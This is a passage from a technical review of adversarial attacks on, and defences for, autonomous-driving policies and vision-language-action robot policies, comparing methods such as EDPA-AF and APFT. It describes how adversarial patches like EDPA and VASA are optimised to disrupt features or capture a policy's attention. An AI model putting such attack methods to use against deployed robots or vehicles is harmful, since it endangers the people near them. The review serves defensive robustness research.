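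The two studies use the same left-turn task and several of the same comparison methods. PPO is an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, and DARRL is an earlier form of adversarial training whose adversary looks only one step ahead. IGCARL is Fan and colleagues' method. The attack column gives the lowest success rate across the three attack sizes in each study.

| Study | Method | Success, no attack | Lowest success under attack | Average speed, no attack |
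|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | PPO | 100% | 1.0% | 13.1 m/s |
| Fan and colleagues | DARRL | 98.5% | 57.3% | 12.8 m/s |
| Fan and colleagues | IGCARL | 100% | 74.5% | 12.6 m/s |
| *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* | PPO | 100% | 10.0% | 13.0 m/s |
| *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* | DARRL | 81.7% | 34.8% | 12.7 m/s |
| *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* | CARRL | 100% | 61.3% | 11.0 m/s |

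With PPO as the undefended controller, robustness retention is 74.5% for IGCARL and 61.3% for CARRL. Neither method lowered success when there was no attack, a much better result than Lechner and colleagues found in their experiments. But CARRL drives 15% more slowly than PPO, so part of its robustness may come from caution.

These figures probably overstate how well the policies would do against the best possible attack. IGCARL scored 74.5% against attacks with $\epsilon=0.03$ but 87.2% at $\epsilon=0.05$. An attacker allowed to change inputs by up to 0.05 could also make the smaller changes, so the attack at 0.05 was evidently weaker than it could have been. DARRL's clean success also differs by 17 points between the studies, which suggests that results depend heavily on how a method is trained. Both attacks directly rewrite a short list of numbers inside the car's computer, which an attacker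 using a printed patch could not do.

### Training against hostile traffic

An adversary can also control another vehicle instead of tampering with the sensors. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, which uses a model of ordinary traffic to generate several paths for that vehicle. It estimates the total reward $J$ the driving policy would earn against each path and selects one with probability proportional to $e^{-J/\tau}$. If $\tau=1$, a path that lowers the policy's reward by 2 more than another is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to be selected. A larger $\tau$ makes the selected paths more varied. The traffic model also learns to generate harmful paths more often, within limits that keep them plausible.

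ADV-0 gives the adversary a different goal from the one Fan and colleagues use. Fan and colleagues reward it only for causing collisions, because an adversary that tries to lower the car's total reward may just slow the car down. ADV-0 trains the adversary to lower the total reward, because one that only seeks collisions won't expose other failures, such as leaving the road. The difference may come partly from their tasks, since the car in Fan and colleagues' simulation controls only its acceleration and so can't steer off the road.

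The older *CAT* (2023) shows that the choice of adversary also affects clean performance. It trained one driving policy against traffic that was regenerated to exploit the policy's current weaknesses, and another against attacks that followed fixed rules. Compared with ordinary training, training against the adaptive traffic reduced the crash rate by 6.46% in recorded traffic and 15.18% in dangerous scenarios, and the car completed about as much of its route. The policy trained against rule-based attacks became so cautious that it completed less of its route.

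### Why prediction error and driving can disagree

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) hardened UniAD and VAD, two models that drive from camera images, by adding adversarial noise during training to the images and to the signals between parts of each model. It reports results from a driving simulator and prediction error, which is the average distance between the planned path and a human driver's path over the next three seconds.

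Hardening raised UniAD's prediction error from 1.08 to 1.28 m without an attack, but lowered it from 2.55 to 1.78 m under AutoAttack, the strongest standard attack tested on it. VAD gained much less. Its error rose from 0.73 to 1.08 m without an attack and fell only from 1.35 to 1.24 m under attack. Oddly, the hardened VAD had a smaller error under some attacks than under none.

*AD²* (2026) defines the simulator's driving score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions such as collisions. A car that completes 80% of its route with a factor of 0.5 scores 40, the same as a car that stops after 40% with no infractions. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a defence prevented crashes or just kept the car moving.

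A fixed attack lowered UniAD's driving score only from 39.4 to 37.9, but lowered VAD's from 37.7 to 25.6. But UniAD was the more fragile model in the prediction tests with transferred attacks. Its error roughly doubled, while VAD's barely changed under two of the three attacks.

Hardened UniAD scored 38.9 under attack, but the attack had done too little damage for this score to be informative. For VAD, the paper gives 35.4 in its table and 26.9 in its text. These figures imply a recovery share of 81% or 10% respectively, so the result is unusable until someone resolves the discrepancy. The paper gives no driving score for the hardened models without an attack.

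The two measures can disagree because a prediction test puts the car back on the human driver's path before every plan. Suppose a car has 80 cm to spare on each side of its lane, and each plan takes it 5 cm to the left. The prediction test records an error of 5 cm every time. On the road, each plan starts where the last one ended, so unless the model steers back, the car reaches the edge of its lane after 16 plans. Another model might err by 20 cm, alternately left and right, and stay in its lane despite a prediction error four times as large. Safe alternatives to what the human driver did, such as waiting behind a bicycle that the driver overtook, also add to the prediction error.

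Even a crash rate may come from a prediction test. In one experiment, *VILTA* (2026) compares three seconds of the car's motion with the recorded paths of other vehicles, which cannot brake or swerve in response.

### When lost clean performance is a safety cost

Some losses of clean performance are only inconvenient. A robot that does not enter a hallway when it should fails its task but hurts nobody, and a car that turns 15% more slowly mostly loses time. The loss makes a controller less safe when the additional failures are dangerous, such as a robot starting to move because it misread a gesture, or a car crashing.

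If all failures are equally dangerous, hardening breaks even, as in the earlier hypothetical example, at an attack rate of

$$p^*=\frac{L}{L+G},$$

where $L$ is the success it loses without an attack and $G$ the success it gains under attack. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, DARRL lost 18.3 points against PPO without an attack and gained 29.5 points under attacks with $\epsilon=0.05$. The break-even rate is 18.3/47.8, so DARRL would be worthwhile only if attackers targeted more than 38% of turns.

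If attackers target one turn in 1,000, they attack 100 of every 100,000 turns. PPO would crash in 87 of those and, going by its test results, in none of the others. DARRL would crash in only 58 of the attacked turns, but also in about 18,300 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. The simulation is deliberately difficult, so these totals are far too high for real roads, but they show how a defence can reduce crashes under attack and still make a car much more dangerous overall.

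CARRL looks far better, with about 4 crashes under attack and none on ordinary turns. It would prevent about 83 crashes, but an increase of just 0.083 percentage points in its crash rate on ordinary turns would cancel that benefit. CARRL had no crashes in 2,500 test turns (500 for each of five training runs), which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.12%. Showing that the rate is below 0.083% would take about 3,600 ordinary turns without a crash, and more if attacks were rarer.

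## How does fine-tuning the visual encoder harden a robot policy?

Retraining a whole policy against attacks can change how it behaves when it is not under attack. Xu and colleagues retrained only OpenVLA's visual encoder, teaching it to keep producing the features that the rest of the model had learned to act on. Later papers call this method EDPA-AF, for adversarial fine-tuning against the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA).

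### What the patch does to the features

*When Robots Obey the Patch* explains that OpenVLA uses two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, to produce its image features. A projector then converts these features into the language model's input format, and an action head turns the language model's output into a movement. Xu and colleagues count the projector as part of the encoder, so they try to protect the features that enter the language model.

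EDPA searches for a patch that maximises a weighted sum of two quantities. The first (weight 0.8) is large when a tile's features are no closer to their clean values than to the features of other tiles. The second (weight 0.2) is how much the patch changes the similarity between the image's features and those of the words in the instruction. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, but no access to the language model and no knowledge of the robot. EDPA made the undefended OpenVLA fail every attempt on all four LIBERO suites.

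*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced two earlier patch attacks that target the robot's actions instead of its features. UADA, the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack, maximises the error in the predicted actions. UPA, the Untargeted Position-aware Attack, focuses on the three numbers that determine which way the robot's hand moves. Both need gradients through the whole model. EDPA-AF doesn't train on either attack, so they are a useful test of whether its protection carries over to other attacks.

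The patches from all three attacks look a little like a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoder has overfitted to the arm's appearance, because the arm takes up much of almost every training image. They point out that π0, whose original training included wrist-camera views, had its success rate fall by only 31 percentage points under EDPA, compared with 75 for OpenVLA. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison only weakly supports their explanation.

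Wang and colleagues' adaptive tests of their joint-sensor defence are more informative, because a patch that had to leave the robot's features intact did little harm. Training the encoder to restore those features therefore seems a sensible defence.

### Training the encoder

EDPA-AF works in five steps:

1. Make a copy of the encoder and freeze it as a reference. Training will change only the other copy.
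2. Start with a patch of random noise, 50 pixels square. It covers about 5% of an image 224 pixels square.
3. Take a batch of images and instructions from recorded robot demonstrations, put the patch into the images, and make it slightly more harmful with one EDPA step.
4. Run the trainable encoder on the images with and without the patch. Compare both sets of features with those that the frozen encoder produces without the patch, and adjust the trainable encoder's weights to reduce the differences.
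5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new batches, replacing the patch with fresh noise after every 1,000 batches.

The encoder therefore trains on both half-finished and strong patches. The resets add variety but limit how strong a training patch can become. With one step per batch, each patch gets at most 1,000 steps, whereas Xu and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 in their attack experiments.

If $\mathcal{E}$ is the trainable encoder and $\mathcal{E}_0$ the frozen one, the training minimises the average over all images $v$ of

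$$\alpha\,\lVert \mathcal{E}(v)-\mathcal{E}_0(v)\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert \mathcal{E}(v\oplus\delta)-\mathcal{E}_0(v)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term preserves the features of clean images. The second pulls the features of an image with the patch $\delta$ towards those of the same image without it. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight. The formula contains no robot actions, so the training needs no labels for the correct movement. The training also doesn't run the language model, which holds most of OpenVLA's weights.

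The language model and action head need no retraining because both loss terms have the same target, $\mathcal{E}_0(v)$. If the loss fell to zero, the language model would receive the same visual features with and without the patch, and the robot would move as it does under the original model on a clean image. Replacing the encoder with a different, more robust one offers no such guarantee, and *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) notes that it requires further training to realign the new features with the action head.

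After training, the developer discards the frozen copy and loads the new weights into the old encoder, so the robot's run-time computation stays the same.

In practice the loss does not reach zero, and its size imperfectly predicts how well the robot will do, because the squared distance gives every tile the same weight. A small error in the tiles that show the gripper may ruin a grasp, while a much larger error in the tiles that show a corner of the table does no harm.

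### Results on LIBERO

Xu and colleagues chose OpenVLA for the main test because it had been the most vulnerable of their three policies. The table gives its failure rates (%) before and after EDPA-AF. Each suite figure comes from 1,500 attempts, with 50 attempts at each of 10 tasks, repeated with three random seeds. The averages and retention are calculated from the suite figures.

| Suite | No patch | Random noise patch | UADA | UPA | EDPA | Retention under EDPA |
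|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 17.9 | 34.8 → 19.4 | 98.9 → 65.4 | 99.1 → 46.6 | 100 → 39.4 | 71% |
| Object | 12.0 → 17.3 | 39.2 → 16.0 | 92.5 → 58.8 | 92.1 → 43.9 | 100 → 58.6 | 47% |
| Goal | 26.9 → 22.8 | 37.9 → 23.0 | 98.6 → 91.6 | 98.9 → 68.3 | 100 → 73.9 | 36% |
| Long | 48.1 → 49.0 | 74.9 → 50.2 | 99.6 → 97.4 | 99.6 → 86.7 | 100 → 91.2 | 17% |
| Average | 25.3 → 26.8 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 97.4 → 78.3 | 97.4 → 61.4 | 100 → 65.8 | 46% |

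Subtracting the failure rates from 100 and adding up the four suites gives an average retention of

$$\frac{60.6+41.4+26.1+8.8}{85.9+88.0+73.1+51.9}=\frac{136.9}{298.9}\approx 46\%.$$

The recovery share is also 46%, because the undefended model had no successes at all under EDPA.

Some of the protection carried over to the other attacks. Average retention was 52% under UPA and 29% under UADA, which did more damage than EDPA on every suite. An attacker who has access to the whole model can choose UADA, so 29% is the more realistic figure for that case. EDPA matters more when the attacker has access only to the encoder, which is plausible because developers often build on public encoders.

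Random noise patches did almost no harm after the fine-tuning. This may help even if nobody attacks the robot, since a new sticker or a patterned cloth could come into view. Noise is only a rough stand-in for such objects, though.

Xu and colleagues report that failures without a patch rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, although their suite figures give 1.5. Failures rose by more than that on Spatial (3.8 points) and Object (5.3), but fell by 4.1 points on Goal. With 1,500 attempts per figure, these changes are too large to attribute to luck in the individual attempts.

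The defence loses 1.5 points without an attack and gains 34.2 under EDPA. By the break-even formula, it is worthwhile if all failures are equally bad and attackers target more than about 4% of attempts. On the Object suite alone, the threshold is 11%.

### Did the patches adapt to the defence?

Xu and colleagues don't specify whether they optimised the EDPA patches again for the hardened encoder. The results would mean more if they had. On three of the four suites, the hardened encoder did better against UPA than against EDPA, even though it was trained on EDPA. This could be because the EDPA patches were newly optimised, or because the UPA patches depended more on quirks of the original encoder.

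*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* reports its own test of EDPA-AF, with patches optimised against the original policies. The test covered the Goal and Long suites and added two other policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. Both use a second camera on the robot's wrist, and for OpenVLA-OFT a patch was placed in both views.

| Policy | Suite | No attack, no defence | EDPA, no defence | EDPA, with EDPA-AF | Retention | Recovery share |
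|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Goal | 79.2% | 0% | 60.4% | 76% | 76% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 53.8% | 0% | 27.6% | 51% | 51% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 97.2% | 22.2% | 96.2% | 99% | 99% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 93.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% | 91% | 90% |
| π0 | Goal | 93.8% | 49.6% | 89.4% | 95% | 90% |
| π0 | Long | 81.0% | 32.8% | 72.6% | 90% | 83% |

OpenVLA's success rate under attack was 60.4% on Goal and 27.6% on Long, compared with 26.1% and 8.8% in the original paper. One would expect the original figures to be lower if Xu and colleagues had used adaptive patches. Re-optimised patches can lower success by that much, since they cut the hardened OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on Long from 85.2% to 43.8%.

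The table's comparison may combine old results with new ones. The hardened OpenVLA's clean success rates, 77.2% on Goal and 51.0% on Long, match those of Xu and colleagues to the decimal, and new training runs would be unlikely to reproduce both exactly.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, doesn't settle the matter either, because its results for EDPA-AF presumably come from Xu and colleagues. All 20 of its average failure rates under the conditions they tested are identical to theirs. That leaves no clearly independent replication for OpenVLA and two incompatible estimates of how much success EDPA-AF preserves under EDPA, of which the lower is safer to plan with.

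### Why long tasks keep so little

In the original results, OpenVLA kept 71% of its success on Spatial but only 17% on Long. Part of the reason is that a long task offers more opportunities to fail. The three short suites together have a retention of 52%. If a Long task were equivalent to two short ones in a row, and the robot kept the same share of its success on each, retention would be 0.52², or 27%. This crude model accounts for much of the drop, but not all of it.

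Errors can also build up, because the second half of a task starts from wherever the first half left the objects. The defence in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* also did worst on Long, and the paper suggests this is because small remaining shifts in what the policy attends to add up over many steps.

Retention may also depend on how much the robot relies on the instruction. Retention on Goal was half that on Spatial, although both suites consist of short tasks. In Spatial the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but in Goal it needs the instruction to know what to do. EDPA is designed to disturb the match between image and words, and EDPA-AF repairs that match only indirectly, by restoring the image features. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the difference.

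Two other policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, kept much more of their success on Long, about 90% under fixed patches. This may be because both completed some tasks under attack even without a defence, while OpenVLA completed none. OpenVLA-OFT also receives readings of the arm's position, which a patch cannot alter.

### What a patch can hide

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that, because their recorded images don't include object positions, a training patch may sometimes cover an important object. They warn that fine-tuning on such images could make the encoder worse.

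If the patch hides a bowl, the target features in the loss still describe the bowl, so the encoder can match them only by inferring what is behind the patch. It might use a visible edge of the bowl, or the positions of bowls in earlier training images. The inference will usually be right in LIBERO, where objects hardly move from their usual positions, but in a real kitchen it could make the robot reach for a bowl that someone has already put away.

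The original experiments were also limited to one hardened policy in simulation. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* later tested EDPA-AF with π0 on a real PiPER arm, using four tasks and 100 attempts per task under each condition. Printed EDPA patches lowered average success from 68.0% to 20.3%, and EDPA-AF raised it to 48.5%. The defended policy therefore retained 71% of the original success rate and recovered 59% of the loss, well below the same policy's results in simulation.

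It is also unclear how well the hardened encoder resists patches of different sizes, because it was trained on only one. Larger EDPA patches did more damage to every undefended policy that Xu and colleagues tested.

### Other ways of matching features

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* also trains only the encoder and also uses a frozen copy as a reference, but it compares the features differently. Its "feature anchor" looks only at their direction:

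$$L_{\text{feat}}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(z_i,\,z_i^{0}\big),$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i^{0}$ are the features of tile $i$ from the trainable and frozen encoders. Doubling every number in $z_i$ would leave this loss unchanged but greatly increase the squared distance in EDPA-AF.

A second term compares pairs of tiles. If the gripper and the cup had similar features in the clean image, they should be equally similar in the patched one. Each tile has an importance $m_i$, based on how much attention the instruction's words give it in the frozen model. Each pair is weighted by $(m_im_j)^2$, so halving the importance of both tiles reduces the pair's weight to one sixteenth. This partly fixes the weakness of EDPA-AF's loss, which treats the gripper and an empty corner alike.

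A third term trains the policy's attention. The researchers removed one term at a time and measured OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial suite. AGSD, their own patch attack, is designed to draw the policy's attention to the patch.

| Training | No patch | Random noise patch | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 14.4% | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Without the feature anchor | 31.6% | 34.9% | 37.2% |
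| Without the comparison of pairs | 14.0% | 21.5% | 35.8% |
| Without the attention term | 14.2% | 44.6% | 87.5% |

The feature anchor seems essential for clean performance, since removing it more than doubled failures when no patch was present. This supports Xu and colleagues' decision to tie the new encoder to the old one.

The last row suggests that matching features does little against AGSD, but it is not a fair test of feature matching in general, because its two feature terms were evidently a weaker defence than the loss that Xu and colleagues used. With only those two terms, a random noise patch caused more failures than it did in the undefended model (35.8%), while EDPA-AF reduced them to 19.4%.

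Developers also retrain encoders to cope with ordinary changes in camera images, and the side effects can be hard to predict. *VLA-Retain* (2026) describes training two policies to handle new camera angles, with three runs for each. X-VLA gained 70 to 74 percentage points on new angles but lost 4 to 7 points on average under other kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT gained 1 to 4 points under those other changes. Hardening an encoder against patches could likewise make it better or worse at handling other changes, such as new lighting. The clean LIBERO score does not measure this, because it comes from scenes much like those in the training data.

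EDPA-AF does poorly against patches that target attention. Under AGSD, OpenVLA failed in 97% of attempts with EDPA-AF, compared with 29% with the full method of *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*. Under a similar attack on a real robot, Yin and Zhang report a success rate of 40.6% with EDPA-AF and 67.4% with their own attention-based training.

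## Does training the policy's attention preserve more robustness?

EDPA-AF teaches the visual encoder to restore its usual features, but it gives little protection against patches that target the policy's attention. Yin and Zhang therefore developed Attention-Protective Fine-Tuning (APFT). Like EDPA-AF, it retrains only the encoder, but it checks how the rest of the model uses the features. In their tests on a robot arm, the policy trained with APFT kept 94% of the undefended policy's success when a patch was in view, compared with 57% for EDPA-AF. No other group appears to have repeated these tests, and some figures in the paper conflict with their sources.

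### How a patch captures attention

To predict an action, the language-model backbone has to collect information from the image. Yin and Zhang focus on the action tokens, the few positions in the model's sequence that determine the robot's movement. An action token gives every image tile $k$ a score $s_k$ and turns the scores into attention weights $a_k$:

$$a_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_k a_k v_k .$$

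Here $v_k$ is the information that tile $k$ supplies. The weights add up to 1, so any attention that goes to a patch leaves less for the gripper and the object it should grasp. Because of the exponential, a patch needs only moderately higher scores to take most of the attention. For example, if an image has 256 tiles with equal scores and a patch covers 13 of them, the patch gets 5% of the attention. If the patch raises the scores of its own tiles by 5, its share becomes 89%.

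Yin and Zhang's heatmaps of one simulated attempt show the action tokens' attention moving to the patch at the first step and staying there. Xu and colleagues had already seen something similar in OpenVLA. They put an EDPA patch in the top-left corner of the image and looked at the attention from the instruction's words to each image tile. In both the first and last layers, most of that attention moved to the patch, while a patch of random noise changed little. EDPA isn't designed to capture attention, so attention capture may be a common side effect of strong patches.

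These heatmaps don't prove that the captured attention causes the failures, because a patch could also do harm by changing $v_k$, the information itself, while the attention weights stay normal.

### The VASA attack

To test their diagnosis, Yin and Zhang designed a printable patch, the Visuomotor Attention-guided Semantic Attack (VASA). They optimised it mainly to increase the attention that action tokens give to the patch, but also to push the image's features away from their clean values and disrupt the match between image and instruction. Another term favours smooth patterns, which survive printing better. Random rotations, shifts and rescaling during optimisation help the patch work from different viewpoints.

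The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites for policies without a defence.

| Policy | No patch | Random noise patch | EDPA | VASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.2% | 49.5% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.2% | 19.7% | 64.8% | 97.7% |
| π0 | 14.5% | 19.2% | 46.1% | 62.6% |

VASA did much more damage than EDPA to the two policies that EDPA had not already disabled. The comparison isn't quite direct, because the EDPA results for these two policies presumably come from Xu and colleagues' paper, whose results they match on every suite.

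Yin and Zhang also tested parts of the attack separately. Against OpenVLA, a patch optimised only to capture attention caused more failures on all four suites than one optimised only to disturb features and the match with the text. This result supports the diagnosis better than the heatmaps do, because the experiment changed the attacker's goal and measured the effect on the robot. It shows that capturing attention is an effective way to attack OpenVLA, but other patches could still work without doing so.

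A patch covering 2% of the image made OpenVLA fail in 70% to 80% of attempts, and one covering about 5% made it fail every time.

### A teacher and a student

APFT trains the encoder in five steps:

1. Make two copies of the policy. The first, called the teacher, stays frozen. In the second, the student, only the visual encoder can change.
2. Take four consecutive frames and their instruction from a recorded demonstration.
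3. Give the clean frames to the teacher, and the same frames with a VASA patch to the student.
4. Compare the two models' features and attention, and adjust the student's encoder to reduce the differences.
5. Repeat with new frames. After training, discard the teacher and deploy the student.

The language model computes the attention weights, so APFT has to run it in both copies and pass gradients back through the student's language model, although that model's weights stay fixed. EDPA-AF does not run the language model, so a training step presumably takes much more computation in APFT than in EDPA-AF. Yin and Zhang trained on an A100, a data-centre GPU, but report no training time.

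As described, APFT's student sees only patched frames, whereas half of EDPA-AF's loss concerns clean images. APFT can therefore preserve clean performance only indirectly. Most of a patched frame is unaltered, so an encoder that handles the unaltered tiles correctly will probably handle a clean frame correctly too.

### The four losses

APFT minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L=0.5\,L_{\text{feat}}+L_{\text{att}}+0.3\,L_{\text{geo}}+0.3\,L_{\text{time}} .$$

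Yin and Zhang set the loss weights in pilot runs and gave the attention loss the largest weight. In the formulas below, $T$ marks the teacher and $S$ the student.

**Features.** The first loss, $L_{\text{feat}}$, is the feature anchor from *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*. It mainly protects the information $v_k$.

**Attention.** The second loss compares where the two models look:

$$L_{\text{att}}=\frac{1}{KH|Q|}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q\in Q}D_{\text{JS}}\big(P^T_{t,h,q}\,\|\,P^S_{t,h,q}\big).$$

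$P_{t,h,q}$ is the list of attention weights that action token $q$ gives to the image tiles in frame $t$. The index $h$ numbers the heads, which are the units a language model uses to compute several such lists in parallel. The loss averages over $K=4$ frames, $H$ heads and the set $Q$ of action tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ measures how much two distributions differ, from zero when they are identical to 0.69 when they don't overlap.

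Suppose the teacher splits its attention equally between the gripper and a cup. If the student gives 80% to the patch and 10% each to the gripper and cup, the divergence is 0.42. If it gives 10% to the patch and 45% each to the gripper and cup, the divergence is 0.04. The loss therefore penalises the student much more when the patch draws most of its attention than when it draws a little.

**Geometry.** The third loss is the comparison of pairs of tiles from the same paper, averaged over the four frames:

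$$L_{\text{geo}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{i,j}M_{t,ij}\,(G^S_{t,ij}-G^T_{t,ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j}M_{t,ij}+\epsilon}.$$

$G_{t,ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of tiles $i$ and $j$, and the weight $M_{t,ij}$ is high when both tiles matter for the instruction. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

**Change of attention over time.** The last loss compares how attention moves from one frame to the next:

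$$L_{\text{time}}=\frac{1}{(K-1)H|Q|}\sum_{t=2}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q\in Q}\big\|\omega_t\odot(\Delta P^S_{t,h,q}-\Delta P^T_{t,h,q})\big\|^2 .$$

$\Delta P$ is the change in the attention weights since the previous frame, and $\omega_t$ gives more weight to tiles that are relevant according to the teacher. If the teacher shifts a fifth of its attention from the gripper to the cup as the arm approaches, the loss trains the student to make the same shift. Yin and Zhang added this loss because an attacked policy tends to keep attending to the patch for many steps.

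This loss adds no new target, because if the student's attention equals the teacher's in every frame, the changes between frames are equal too. It only penalises certain errors more heavily, so it will probably help less than the attention loss.

### Results in simulation

Yin and Zhang hardened OpenVLA and ran 50 attempts per task, repeated three times. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four suites. It lists EDPA-AF twice because Yin and Zhang's figures differ from those of Xu and colleagues, who developed it.

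| Attack | No defence | EDPA-AF, Yin and Zhang | EDPA-AF, Xu and colleagues | APFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 26.5% | 26.8% | 23.3% |
| Random noise patch | 49.5% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 24.1% |
| UADA | 97.9% | 71.9% | 78.3% | 25.0% |
| UPA | 98.8% | 56.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| EDPA | 100% | 66.8% | 65.8% | 25.7% |
| VASA | 100% | 96.6% | – | 25.9% |

Under VASA, the policy trained with APFT succeeded in 74.1% of attempts, compared with 76.8% for the undefended policy without a patch, so retention was 96%. The recovery share was also 96%, because the undefended policy never succeeded under VASA. On the Long suite, retention was 90%, compared with 17% for EDPA-AF under EDPA.

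APFT lowered clean performance by only 0.1 percentage points. By the break-even formula, it would be worthwhile if attackers targeted more than about one attempt in 700. However, Yin and Zhang warn that tying the encoder to the teacher could make the policy generalise less well to unfamiliar scenes and objects. They did not test this.

The mismatches in the EDPA-AF columns look like copying errors. On the Object suite, the failure rate that Xu and colleagues measured under UPA (43.9%) appears under UADA, and their rate under EDPA (58.6%) appears under UPA. The EDPA row shows 99.8%, which *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* gives for a different attack. On Long, the figures under UPA and EDPA are 51.5% and 54.0% instead of 86.7% and 91.2%. The two lower figures match the results of the defence in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, which comes from the same laboratory.

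These errors don't create APFT's advantage. On average, they make EDPA-AF look better under UADA and UPA and slightly worse under EDPA. With the original figures, APFT leads by 37 to 53 percentage points under these three attacks. But the errors make the paper unsuitable for comparing the two defences suite by suite.

### Which losses matter

Yin and Zhang also trained versions of APFT with some of the losses missing. Their failure rates were:

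| Training | No patch | Random noise patch | VASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four losses | 23.3% | 24.0% | 25.9% |
| Without features | 31.6% | 34.9% | 44.4% |
| Without attention | 23.8% | 44.6% | 87.5% |
| Without geometry | 23.5% | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Without change over time | 23.5% | 24.6% | 28.6% |
| Attention only | 33.5% | 41.1% | 54.4% |
| Geometry only | 27.9% | 59.8% | 81.6% |

Removing the attention loss did by far the most damage under VASA. With this loss alone, though, the policy failed in more than half of its attacked attempts and a third of its clean ones. The encoder evidently has to keep both its features and the policy's attention to them close to the teacher's. The loss for changes over time made little difference, as its formula suggests. Its 2.7-point benefit could be due to chance, since it is slightly less than the sum of the two reported margins of error (1.8 and 1.1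 points).

A serious problem with this table is that either it or the ablation discussed earlier from *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* probably reuses figures from the other, although that ablation covers only the Spatial suite and a defence without the fourth loss. The tables have 18 corresponding entries. All 18 margins of error are identical, as are eight of the failure rates, including the 87.5% without the attention loss. Separate experiments would almost never agree this closely. In the APFT paper, the row for the full method matches the average over four suites, but some of the other rows may describe Spatial alone.

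The main finding probably holds even if 87.5% is a Spatial figure. The right comparison is then with the full method on Spatial, which failed in only 15.6% of attempts under VASA. But in that case the two papers provide only one experiment on the attention loss, though they may appear to provide two.

### Two thousand trials on a real arm

The robot experiment used a PiPER tabletop arm and five tasks. Yin and Zhang ran 100 trials per task under each of four conditions, 2,000 in all. They varied the position of the target, the distracting objects and the camera's view, and randomised the order of the trials. The table gives success rates.

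| Task | No patch, no defence | VASA, no defence | VASA, EDPA-AF | VASA, APFT | APFT's retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 79% | 28% | 50% | 76% | 96% |
| Open a drawer | 75% | 25% | 45% | 70% | 93% |
| Sort a cube | 70% | 24% | 43% | 66% | 94% |
| Pour liquid | 68% | 24% | 36% | 64% | 94% |
| Stack cubes | 66% | 14% | 29% | 61% | 92% |
| Average | 71.6% | 23.0% | 40.6% | 67.4% | 94% |

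APFT's recovery share is

$$\frac{67.4-23.0}{71.6-23.0}=\frac{44.4}{48.6}\approx 91\%,$$

compared with 36% for EDPA-AF. With 500 trials per condition, chance cannot explain a lead of almost 27 points. It could explain the 4 points between APFT under attack and the undefended policy without a patch. Allowing for chance in both figures, APFT's true retention could be anywhere from about 86% to just over 100%.

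The experiment did not test the APFT-trained policy without a patch, so it is unknown how much the defence lowers clean success on the real arm. If the loss were 5 points, the defence would be worthwhile only when attackers targeted more than about 10% of attempts. The loss in simulation was 0.1 points, which makes such a large loss unlikely, but EDPA-AF did much worse on a PiPER arm than its simulation results suggested.

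Yin and Zhang also do not name the policy that controlled the arm. It may have been a different model from the one they hardened in simulation, because their robot had a fixed camera and a wrist camera, while the standard OpenVLA uses only one view. That would matter for APFT, because the attention loss requires access to the right tokens. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* chose OpenVLA for this reason and notes that someone would first have to find the corresponding pathways in policies such as π0.

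Some of the trials may not be new. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* reports an experiment on the same type of arm with three of these tasks. Its success rates for stacking are also 66% without a patch, 14% under attack and 29% with EDPA-AF. Three matching rates for the same task suggest that the papers share data. In that experiment, the related defence without the fourth loss reached 65.0% under attack, compared with 72.0% for the undefended policy without a patch.

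### Did the patches adapt to APFT?

For the simulated VASA test, Yin and Zhang re-optimised the patches using the hardened encoder's gradients, so the 25.9% is an adaptive result. They don't say whether they did the same for UADA, UPA or EDPA, so APFT's low failure rates under those attacks may have been measured with patches made for the original policy.

The distinction matters because VASA is also the attack that APFT trains on. An attacker who can optimise a new patch could choose a different goal. UADA would be a natural choice, since it maximises the error in the robot's actions regardless of how the error arises. It could alter the information from the tiles and leave the attention weights almost normal. The encoder's feature anchor might resist this, but testing that would require a new UADA patch optimised against the hardened policy.

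The adaptive patches also did surprisingly little harm, raising the failure rate to 25.9%, compared with 24.1% for random noise patches. On the Object suite they did slightly less damage than EDPA patches. Either APFT removes nearly everything that VASA can exploit, or the new attack was too weak, as in the original tests of several classifier defences that Croce and colleagues re-examined. Optimising the patches for longer, from many random starting patterns, would help to show which explanation is right.

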